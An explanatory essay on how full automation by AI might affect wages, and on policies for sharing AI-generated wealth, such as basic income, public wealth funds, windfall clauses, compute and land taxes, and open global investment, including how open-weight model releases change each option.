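Comparative advantage is the principle that two parties gain by specialising and trading even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can draft 20 contracts or give four haircuts, and a person can draft one contract or give one haircut. In the time it takes to give one haircut, the machine could draft five contracts, while the person could draft only one. If machine time is limited, it makes sense to leave haircuts to people, even though the machine cuts hair four times as fast.

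The person's pay then depends on what machine time costs.

| Rent for an hour of machine time | Cost of a haircut by machine | Most a person can earn in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $50 | $50 |
| $40 | $10 | $10 |
| $2 | $0.50 | $0.50 |

In the last row the person still has a comparative advantage in haircuts and can find work, but cannot live on the pay. Barnett (2025) makes this point in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, published by Epoch AI. He argues that anyone can find a job by accepting a low enough wage, so what matters is whether the wage is enough to live on.

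Machine labour could become that cheap because its owners can copy it. Barnett treats AGI as an enormous increase in the supply of labour. He uses a standard formula in which output is *A* × *L*ᵃ × *K*ᵇ × *W*ᶜ, where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and railways, *W* is land, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. The table uses illustrative exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land.

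| Change | Wage afterwards (100 = before) |
|---|---|
| Machines make the supply of labour ten times larger | 40 |
| Capital also grows tenfold | 79 |
| Better technology also raises output by half | 119 |

Barnett thinks something like the last row could hold for many years, because machines would speed up research. But he argues that technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, a factor far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, scarce land and energy would push wages down, as scarce farmland did before the Industrial Revolution. Back then, wages could not stay below subsistence because workers starved, which made labour scarcer. Machines would remove that floor because they need only electricity, and they would compete with farmers for land. Barnett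 guesses there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

This forecast covers only wages, and people can have other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, partly because people also have investment income. They work at Mechanize, a company with an interest in automation. Their argument offers little to people with no investments, the group Hibbard was worried about.

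### A rise in wages before a collapse

Economists disagree about how wages would behave on the way to full automation. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide work into small tasks that need different amounts of computation to automate. As computers improve, machines can do more of these tasks. Wages rise at first because the economy produces more and still needs people for the remaining tasks. But automation also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which eventually lowers wages.

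One of the paper's examples has ten units of capital for every unit of labour, and tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. The wages in this table come from the paper's formula.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage (1 = no automation) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 83% | 6.7 |
| 88% | 3.4 |
| 91% | 1.0 |

At 91 per cent, so few tasks need a person that some people have to do work that machines also do, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital. The table holds capital fixed, but in reality people would invest in more of it, which supports wages. The outcome therefore depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases.

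| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Each year, 1 per cent of the tasks that still need people; some always remain | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows by about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
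| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, but a long tail of tasks remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

Hibbard's premise that machines will do every job better matches the two AGI scenarios. In the baseline scenario, output grows by 18 per cent a year after wages collapse, so the economy could boom while workers gain nothing.

Korinek and Suh also found that wages do worse when a resource is scarce. If minerals or land account for a tenth of output, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual. Automating research helps wages, because faster technical progress raises all incomes. They did not model the two effects together. Society might also reserve some jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests. A government could keep wages growing by slowing automation more generally, but the economy would eventually lose almost all of its potential output. Such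 a limit would be harder to enforce with published models, because any employer could have a copy.

### Wages tied to the cost of compute

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, is more optimistic about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumes that machines can do all valuable work but that compute is limited. A person who does a job frees compute for other work, and can earn what that compute is worth. The haircut table uses the same reasoning. Restrepo expects people to keep working and average wages to be higher than before AGI.

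Restrepo agrees with Hibbard that the wealth would go to the owners of compute. Suppose people's work is worth 50 units a year and stays there, while the output of compute grows from 50 units to 4,950. No worker's pay has fallen, but labour's share of income has dropped from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. Restrepo expects that share to approach zero, with almost all income going to the owners.

Restrepo expects machines to take over all essential, or "bottleneck", work, including energy, food and defence. Comparative advantage might at first leave some of this work to people. But if the number of people doing it stayed fixed while machines did ever more of the other essential work, the human part would hold back the whole economy, and using machines there too would become profitable. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as crafts, hospitality and academic economics. Fortune (2026)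 presents this as good news, because most human work would not be important enough to replace. But wages for that work would be below the cost of the compute needed to do it, because otherwise machines would take it over.

Restrepo's optimism depends on compute and the energy that runs it growing without limit. His model does not treat land as a separate resource, and in Korinek and Suh's model a fixed resource is enough to bring wages down. The average wage can also rise while many people's wages fall. Restrepo has served on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.

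Wages also depend on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all present computers together perform about 10²¹. By those figures, existing computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people, and replacing a person would be very expensive. But Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier AI agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. Agents evidently need less compute than a brain for the work they can do, so the ceiling on pay for that work is much lower than the brain estimates imply.

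Physical work may hold out longer. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adapts Restrepo's model to account for the large amount of computation machines need for perception and movement, which people find easy. If that amount stays high enough relative to the available compute, people keep these jobs for a long time and labour keeps a meaningful share of income. People may also be needed to check machines' work, because somebody is liable for mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats such advantages as precarious, since AI is getting better at measurement and simulation. A superintelligent machine could presumably also design better robots.

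The economists Benzell and Fradkin discuss Restrepo's paper in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell puts the chance that real wages will rise within a century of AGI at about 70 per cent, while Fradkin has no firm view. Barnett sees a 2 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence over a similar period, so wages under full automation are very uncertain. Hibbard was probably wrong about 100 per cent unemployment, but the economists who disagree about wages mostly agree that income would shift from workers to owners.

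### A task that costs $30, $10 or $2

Publishing a model changes which owners benefit. Suppose a person charges $30 for an hour-long task, such as preparing a set of accounts. A closed model does it equally well for $10, and the compute costs $2. The developer could charge almost $30 if it had no competitors, but other closed models keep the price at $10. The developer makes $8 on each task.

If the developer publishes the weights, any hosting company can run the model. The hosts undercut one another until the price is close to $2. The $8 saving goes first to whoever was paying for the task. If that is a company with little competition, its owners can keep it as profit. If the company has competitors that also use the model, they will cut their prices, and the savings will reach customers.

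The person doing the accounts is worse off, because she could keep the work before publication by charging a little under $10 and now has to charge under $2. Cheaper goods help her only a little. Suppose she used to spend $12 of each $30 on things that machines now provide for a fifteenth of the price, and $18 on rent and food, whose prices have not changed. The same purchases now cost $18.80, and she earns less than $2.

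That assumes there are enough chips. Suppose customers want a million tasks a day at $10 each and three million at $2, but hosts can run only two million. Customers would then bid the price up to about $6.

| | Person | Closed model | Published model, enough chips | Published model, too few chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the task | $30 | $10 | $2 | $6 |
| Buyer's saving compared with hiring a person | None | $20 | $28 | $24 |
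| Developer's profit | None | $8 | None | None |
| Extra income for owners of compute | None | None | None | $4 |
| Most that a person can charge | $30 | $10 | $2 | $6 |

Data centre owners get half of the $8 because chips are scarce. The shortage also lets the person charge three times as much as she could if chips were plentiful, which fits Restrepo's claim that scarce compute supports wages. The data centre owners may have to share their $4 with chip makers, power companies and landowners, depending on what is hardest to get.

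Korinek and Suh expect scarce compute to earn very high returns only until investors have built enough of it. While people and machines share a task, each additional chip lowers wages. Once machines have taken over the task completely, more chips raise wages in the remaining human work. Investors can't expand the supply of land and minerals in the same way, so the owners of these resources could keep their gains permanently.

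Publishing the model removes the developer's profit from it without giving workers a new income. It spreads wealth among more owners, but people who own no shares, chips or land gain only through lower prices. Part of the benefit also goes to the few companies that own most AI compute.

### The cost of training

Bostrom points out that software and algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Any price above the running cost turns away people who would have benefited. In the example, the $10 price prevents two million tasks a day, each worth an average of $4 more to customers than it costs to run. Publishing the model would create that $8 million a day in value if there were enough chips. It would also move $8 million a day from the developer to its existing customers, leaving less money to develop future models.

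But the developer's $8 million a day also pays for research. Suppose it spent $1.2 billion on training the model, which takes 150 days to earn back. If a free model of equal ability appears after four months and removes the profit, the developer loses about $240 million. If the free model takes eight months, the developer makes about $720 million. Most estimates of the capability lag fall between four and eight months. Real developers keep some customers after a free competitor arrives and replace their own models often, so the example shows only how strongly profit depends on the lag.

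Bostrom lists several reasons why companies would still invest if everyone published their research. Copying an idea takes time, so its originator has a head start. Doing research also helps a company understand other people's work, and talented researchers like to publish. A company can also profit from owning something that becomes more valuable as the idea spreads, as a software company does when it gives away a program and sells support for it. Openness would also save money on patents and duplicated research. Bostrom could not say whether a general rule requiring openness would speed up AI or slow it down. If it slowed progress a lot, he thought, the loss would outweigh the benefit of lower prices. Someone who thinks developers are moving too fast to be safe might see that slowdown as an advantage.

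### Free models in the American market

Open models already hold down prices. On OpenRouter, a service that lets customers choose among many models, open-weight models handled 60 per cent of American traffic in August 2026, measured in tokens. Most of those models were Chinese. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. These figures come from a joint investigation of Chinese models that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published in November, as reported by Uren (2026).

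The 60 per cent figure is a poor estimate of the whole market. It leaves out companies that run open models on their own computers, which the committees thought could make it far too low. It also leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. People who use a service for comparing models are probably more willing than most to switch to a cheaper one.

Comparing prices per token also exaggerates the savings. Park (2026) reports that a million input tokens cost $0.14 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $5.00 with GPT-5.5, about 36 times as much. But these models are not equally capable, and a weaker model may need more tokens or more human help to finish the same job, so the gap for a whole task can be much smaller. In AISI's simulated attack, GLM-5.2 cost a little over half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.5.

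Park gives a more typical saving of 60 to 90 per cent compared with the leading American products. At that rate, a company that spends $1 million a year on a closed model would save $600,000 to $900,000 by switching, if the open model did the work equally well. The committees did not calculate what it costs to run open models privately. Companies also switch for other reasons. Airbnb told the investigators that it valued the flexibility of open models, and Anysphere built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

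The publishers mostly earn money from products and services that go with the model, as Bostrom described. According to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*, Chinese laboratories use cheap models to attract developers to their parent companies' cloud services, then sell them compute, support and business contracts. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, compares this to how Huawei sold telecoms equipment, and thinks customers will come to depend on the seller. Chip makers have a similar interest. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that Nvidia benefits when many organisations train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips.

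China may also benefit in ways that do not appear in AI companies' accounts. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that cheap open models help Chinese factories and robot makers adopt AI, and that the data these firms collect can improve later models.

These sources of income may not cover the cost of training. Volunteers can write ordinary open-source software in their spare time, but as Artzi points out, training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. If Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones, as American officials allege, closed developers paid part of that cost. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses and getting help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute.

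If so, part of American customers' savings comes from the Chinese state and investors, who could stop paying. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The committees want to reduce American dependence on China, so they have reason to stress this danger, but any publisher that loses money on a free model will eventually have to charge for something, find a sponsor or stop.

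### The labour market in late 2026

So far AI has had little visible effect on total employment. The American unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimated that building data centres had added 319,000 construction jobs above the previous trend.

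The layoff count is rough. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out companies that use AI to avoid hiring. But even a much larger number would not confirm Hibbard's forecast, since earlier kinds of automation also put many people out of work while total employment grew.

Low unemployment does not refute the forecast either. Hibbard was writing about machines that do every job better than people, and today's AI does not. In Korinek and Suh's model, everyone stays employed throughout, so unemployment would remain low even if wages collapsed. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* suggests that wages may not give a clear signal soon. In its most extreme scenario for 2030, GDP is 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI, wages in office and other cognitive jobs are 11.5 per cent lower, and wages in other jobs are higher.

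Someone who watched only average wages might get little warning before they fell. In Korinek and Suh's example with fixed capital, wages peak when machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks and have halved by the time machines can do 88 per cent.

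## Ways of sharing income and ownership

If wages can halve soon after they peak, people need another source of income before wages fall. Hibbard's paper on open-source AI left others to choose how to provide it, but his essay on the social contract, published the same year, relays one suggestion.

### A pension from birth

Hibbard took the idea from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who proposed that countries gradually lower the state pension age until people qualify at birth. US Social Security already keeps records of nearly everyone and sends monthly payments, so the government could lower the age by a year whenever machines had displaced enough workers.

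There are about 4 million Americans at each year of age, and the average retired worker receives about $2,000 a month. Each one-year cut in the retirement age would cost roughly $100 billion a year. Paying the same amount to all 340 million Americans would cost about $8.2 trillion a year, which is a quarter of what the country now produces each year and more than the federal budget.

Social Security gets most of its money from a 12.4 per cent tax on wages. If wages fell from 60 to 10 per cent of national income, the tax would raise a sixth as large a share of that income. Openly released AI models could speed up this fall in wages. Moravec's plan could still work after open release, but only if the government paid for it by taxing something other than work.

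Hibbard thought rising productivity would make the plan affordable. The system's trustees had assumed productivity growth would slow from 2.9 to 1.7 per cent a year, and expected the pension reserve to run out by 2042. Over their 75-year forecast, growth of 1.7 per cent would multiply output per hour by 3.5, and growth of 2.9 per cent would multiply it by 8.5. Hibbard thought people who wanted to raise the retirement age were planning for the wrong future. The system's finances have not yet improved, and in 2025 the trustees expected the retirement fund to run out in 2033.

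He also opposed a plan to put each person's contributions into a private account, which would stop them from subsidising other people's benefits. He called this the opposite of what people will need when machines create great wealth but displace workers. Before any growth, someone who paid in $5,000 a year for 40 years would have $200,000, while someone who paid in the same amount each year but was replaced by a machine after five years would have $25,000. If both accounts paid out 5 per cent a year, the first person would get $10,000 a year and the second $1,250.

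Private accounts, however, can hold shares, and most economists who model full automation expect owners of capital to gain the most. Hibbard's objection to accounts that people fill from their own wages does not apply to the Trump Accounts that Congress created in 2025, into which the government puts $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), the Treasury wants to enrol up to 60 million children automatically, and Elon Musk has pledged one SpaceX share, then worth about $146, to every American child. These sums are far too small to replace wages, since $1,000 earning 5 per cent brings in $50 a year.

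### Basic income and its trials

A pension from birth is a form of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that countries might need a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. He suggested paying for it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or 13 per cent of national output.

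The economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported in 2024 on a trial in Texas and Illinois that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The people who got the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and spent much of the extra time on leisure. They were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job, and their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower. The team also found that stress fell and access to food improved at first, but these gains faded after the first year.

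In a larger trial in Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave money to everyone in nearly 200 villages. Some adults are receiving about 75 cents a day for 12 years, while others received it for two years or got a lump sum. After about two years, Abhijit Banerjee and his co-authors found no fall in the total amount people worked, though many had moved from wage labour to running small businesses.

These trials are good evidence that a modest payment does not make most people stop working. That would matter during a transition in which the economy still needed some workers, but it would matter little if machines did all the work. The Americans in the trial knew the payments would end, and they lived among people with jobs. The thousand recipients, spread over two states, were too few to affect rents or wages. Donors funded both trials, so the results don't show how taxpayers would respond to paying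 for such a program. The fading health gains suggest that money alone may not replace the other things people get from work.

Basic income does not depend on closed models, but the funding sources Amodei suggests might. A tax on AI developers would raise little if free models took away their profits. A capital gains tax would also cover gains on shares in other companies, including those that buy AI and keep the savings as profit, but investors can delay paying it by not selling their shares.

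### A public fund of AI shares

A government could instead own part of the AI companies and pay people from the returns. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, taxes on automated labour, and safety nets that would start automatically, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that incremental policy changes would not be enough.

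Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most ambitious version that June. His bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, of half the stock of leading AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue, according to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders estimates that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion and could start by paying out 5 per cent a year. That is $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each American. A basic income of $1,000 a month would pay about 12 times as much.

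If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to make its payments. Selling 5 per cent of its holding each year would leave it with less than half its shares after 14 years, though the payments would hold steady if the share price rose by about 5 per cent a year. Sanders argues that the companies would bear the loss if their value fell. The government would not owe anyone money, but people relying on the payments would receive less.

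Free models could lower the fund's value. Suppose half of the $7 trillion reflects profits that investors expect from selling access to models, and open-weight models remove four-fifths of those profits. The fund would then be worth $4.2 trillion and pay about $620 a person. It would own no shares in the Chinese companies that published many of the competing models. The loss would be smaller if the fund also owned shares in chip makers, data centres and power companies, which could gain from the extra use of free models. Norway spreads its oil money across thousands of foreign companies for a similar reason. Its fund is worth $2.3 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*.

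Sanders also wants the public to have control over the companies, through a seven-member commission nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. It would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. The New Republic points out that taxpayers would come to depend on companies that displace workers and burn a lot of fossil fuel. The commission would face the same conflict over safety, because delaying a dangerous model might also cut everyone's payment. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of government stakes in companies.

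A public stake in AI companies has support in both parties. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) describes a poll in which most Americans favoured AI companies handing over half their stock. According to another report by Tom's Hardware, Vice-President JD Vance said that President Trump supports a public stake but prefers giving people ownership in advance to sending them cash. The Trump administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) noted that no legal mechanism existed for doing the same with OpenAI. Sanders's bill would create one, but Congress has not passed it.

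*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may welcome a public shareholder as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned a large part of these companies would have a reason to protect them from free models. It might restrict open releases to keep up payments to its citizens, even where the releases were safe and would have lowered prices.

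### Pledges to share extreme profits

Companies could also promise to share very large profits before they earn them. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon and colleagues, proposes that companies sign contracts to give away a rising share of their profits if these ever become so large that only a transformative breakthrough could explain them. The promise costs a company little when it signs, because such profits still seem unlikely.

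Suppose a clause takes 1 per cent of yearly profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the world's output, and 20 per cent of anything above that. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so payments would start when profits passed $120 billion and rise much faster above $1.2 trillion.

| Company's yearly profit | Payment under the clause |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | Nothing |
| $500 billion | $3.8 billion |
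| $2 trillion | $171 billion |

Open release weakens this arrangement more than any of the others. If a free model cut the company's profit from $2 trillion to $500 billion, the payment would fall by 98 per cent. Customers might gain much more from lower prices than recipients lost, but only people who could afford to buy things would benefit.

Anthropic has announced a similar plan, based on the company's value instead of its profits. In October 2026 it said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval. At the board's discretion, the fund would get a further 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline, according to Sultan and Shah in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*. Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline.

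The size of the fund's stake would depend heavily on how increases in the company's value are counted. Suppose the value rises tenfold. If each step is a 50 per cent rise on the last, there are five full steps and the fund could reach 15 per cent of the shares. If each step is half the original baseline, there are 18 steps and the fund could reach 41 per cent. A 5 per cent stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion. Distributing a twentieth of that each year would give each American about $7.

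According to Anthropic's announcement, quoted in Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), the fund might make large donations to charities or "direct distributions to specific populations". Nobody outside the company has a right to a payment. Anthropic estimates that about a fifth of its shares will go to public purposes, counting the fund, the founders' pledges to give away 80 per cent of their wealth and a scheme that matches employees' donations.

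OpenAI has changed such a promise. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit. The October 2025 restructuring removed the cap and instead gave the nonprofit a stake of about 26 per cent. The stake is worth more than the old promise unless OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, which is the situation a windfall clause is meant to cover.

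### Taxes on compute, land and spending

Every copy of a model needs chips and electricity, so governments could tax compute even if developers published their models and earned nothing from them. In the accounting example, a task costs $2 in compute and sells for $10 when models are closed. Customers buy a million tasks a day at that price and three million at $2. The table compares a 50% tax on the developer's profit with a $1 tax on the compute for each task, assuming the closed model's price stays at $10.

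| Tax | Closed model | Published model, enough chips | Published model, too few chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the developer's profit | $4 million a day | Nothing | Nothing |
| $1 of compute tax per task | $1 million a day | $2.75 million a day | $2 million a day |

When there are enough chips, customers pay the compute tax through a price rise to $3, and they buy 250,000 fewer tasks. When chips are scarce, the price stays at $6 and data centre owners pay the tax out of their extra income. The government could then take up to $4 a task, or $8 million a day, without raising the price. But a tax that high would discourage the building of more data centres and so prolong the shortage.

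Companies are spending nearly $1 trillion a year on AI equipment and buildings. A 20 per cent tax on this would raise at most $200 billion a year, and less if it slowed construction. Officials could collect the tax from the few companies that make advanced chips, so it would also reach people who run models at home. Its main weakness is that developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less compute, so a fixed charge per chip would capture a shrinking share of that work's value.

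Land, by contrast, cannot be moved abroad, and nobody can make less of it in response to a tax. In Barnett's example of an automated economy, landowners receive a tenth of output. If that held for the American economy, taxing half their rent would raise about $1.6 trillion a year. Publishing AI models would not reduce this revenue, and might raise it if cheap machine labour made land the scarce resource. The tax would be politically difficult because many voters own homes and would pay now for protection against a future that may not arrive.

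General taxes on capital could raise the most if Restrepo is right that nearly all income will go to the owners of machines. Growth would also make Moravec's pension easier to fund. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, output grows by 18 per cent a year after wages collapse, so it would be more than five times as large after ten years. A pension at today's level would then take 5 per cent of output, compared with 25 per cent now. Pensioners could still become poorer if rents rose as fast as output.

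### Public computers and publicly owned models

Governments could also give people computing power. In 2025 Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with 5,448 Nvidia chips, and California passed a law to plan a public computing service called CalCompute. Both are mainly for research. If Britain used all of Isambard-AI to run a published model the size of Kimi K3 for its citizens, with about 16 chips and 50 conversations per copy, the supercomputer could hold about 17,000 conversations at once. Each of Britain's 69 million people would get one ten-minute conversation every four weeks.

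Sam Altman suggested in 2024 that everyone might receive a "universal basic compute", a share of an AI system's capacity that they could use, sell or donate. If OpenAI divided all the chips it was using at the end of 2025 among everyone in the world, and each chip rented for $2 an hour, a person's share would be worth less than $4 a year. Taxpayers or shareholders would have to pay for far more capacity before anyone could live on their share.

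Open release makes public compute cheaper because the government has to supply only the hardware. If the model is publicly owned, the government also doesn't depend on a private publisher. Two Swiss universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre published such a model, Apertus, in September 2025, with its weights, data and training code. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Public services like these could give everyone advice and teaching, but they would not cover rent or food. A government that hosted everybody's conversations would also need strict limits on reading them.

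### Open global investment

Nick Bostrom (2025) suggests in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that one or more companies should develop AGI under government safety rules, and that people and governments worldwide should be free to buy shares in them. Some shares could carry many more votes than others, and those with the most votes could go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Governments would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes.

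He gives three main reasons. Property law is older and better tested than any new institution for AGI. Rival countries that own part of the leading company have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. The arrangement is close to what already exists, so countries could adopt it quickly.

Bostrom also argues that it would be less unequal than an American government project. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's ownership of shares. If Americans owned a nationalised project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 0.96, because Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's people.

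Both figures are close to the maximum. An equal share for every person would score 0, and Bostrom leaves out such arrangements mainly because he doubts that powerful people would accept them. Shares also reward people in proportion to what they already have. If a company's value rises tenfold, an investor's $10,000 becomes $100,000, and the $10 a farmer could spare becomes $100. Bostrom replies that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares for people too poor to invest, and that governments could tax profits and dividends as usual.

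Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026 came close to the model in some respects. It raised about $81 billion before the sale of extra shares to meet demand, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Bostrom wanted both profits and votes to be widely spread, but buyers of Anthropic's shares got little control. The founders' majority of the general vote decides three of the seven board seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills the other four.

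Open release would leave investors with less profit to share. Bostrom notes that competition among several companies would already take away much of the profit, and he counts this as a gain for equality because customers benefit. Lower profits also weaken his case for peace between rivals, because they give a Chinese investor less reason to care about an American company's success. His proposed promise against confiscatory taxes conflicts with Sanders's bill, so a country would have to choose between reassuring investors and taking half their shares.

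### Countries without AI companies

Analysts told The Center Square, an American news service, that Sanders's bill would drive AI companies abroad. A tax on existing stock is hard to avoid once the government has announced it, but founders could register their next company elsewhere. Data centres can also move to places with cheap power, since they serve customers over the internet. A government can limit this by taxing spending where the customer lives. Such a tax would not cover the use of models that people run themselves, but it would cover what they buy with the money they earn using them.

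Countries could also agree on a common tax rate. In 2021, more than 130 agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent. In January 2026, however, the United States, where most leading AI developers are based, negotiated an exemption for US-based companies from the tax's main provisions.

Hibbard wanted countries to share the machines' wealth "on an international scale", but did not say which institution would do it. The table shows how much less each person would receive if the money were shared worldwide, assuming a world population of 8.3 billion.

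| Source of money | Yearly total | Per American | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund, paying out 5 per cent | $350 billion | $1,030 | $42 |
| 20 per cent tax on the world's AI investment | $200 billion | $590 | $24 |
| Windfall clause at a company earning $2 trillion | $171 billion | $500 | $21 |
| Half of the rent on American land | $1.6 trillion | $4,700 | $190 |

None of these would replace a wage in the United States, but the money goes much further among the very poor. If the fund's $350 billion went only to the roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, each would receive about $440 a year, or $1.20 a day, compared with the Kenyan villagers' 75 cents. American voters would have to agree to send it all abroad, which seems unlikely because Sanders has promised it to them. Bostrom thinks that if AI made rich countries astronomically rich, foreign aid of a fraction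 of 1 per cent of their output would be enough.

People in poor countries can benefit from published AI models without waiting for a treaty or a vote abroad. A clinic in Malawi, for example, can use a published medical model for the price of running it. The clinic still needs computers, electricity and medicines, so open models can lower the cost of what people need but don't replace transfers of money.

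### Keeping payments without bargaining power

A system for sharing income has to last as well as be generous. Hibbard feared rulers who no longer need their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends this fear to the whole economy, arguing that companies and governments could lose their reasons to serve people even if no machine ever plans a takeover. Losses in one area make losses in others worse. For example, a company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to lobby for weaker public protections.

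Payments can shrink even when recipients have considerable power. Alaska uses its oil wealth to pay nearly every resident a yearly dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor cut it by about half, to $1,022, to help close a budget gap. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that politicians could set the amount. This was an ordinary budget dispute, and Alaskans had jobs and votes. People who depended on the payment for food, and whose government didn't need their taxes, would be in a much weaker position.

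One proposal is to give people property instead of payments. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann argue that civilisation serves people who have something to offer in exchange, so people will need capital once their skills have little value. They expect that taking capital from its current owners would provoke resistance, so they favour Inheritance Day, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. Everyone alive on a chosen day would receive an equal, tradeable claim to the unowned resources of space. The Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion stars, or about 12 per person.

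Publishing AI models wouldn't affect people's claims to resources in space, but those claims would be worth almost nothing until someone could reach the resources. People in urgent need might sell theirs for a few dollars before then. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty also forbids countries to claim territory in space, so governments would probably have to agree on new rules.

Shares are also only as safe as the laws that protect them, and a government that can ignore its citizens can take their shares as easily as it can stop their pensions. Bostrom responds that widely held shares give powerful people and foreign governments a reason to defend everyone's property rights, because their own depend on the same rules. This helps protect against a government that seizes a whole company, but less against one that takes shares only from small investors.

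He also considers relying on generosity. If one person came to own 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1 per cent of them, everyone now alive could have about ten solar systems. He doubts that this would reassure anyone in advance, because nobody knows whether such wealth will exist or how people would behave once they had it. Under Hibbard's rule about what machines must value, machines would help people whether or not their owners felt generous, though this would not hold for retrained copies.

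Citizens have the most bargaining power while their country still needs them, so it matters when a policy starts. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* ties its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At about 5 per cent, it would expand accounts that give people capital and let them hold stakes in AI companies. At 10 per cent, it would add longer or larger unemployment insurance and help with basic needs. It leaves basic income, public wealth funds and wider equity sharing for "unprecedented" unemployment, where Anthropic says it is less certain what would work.

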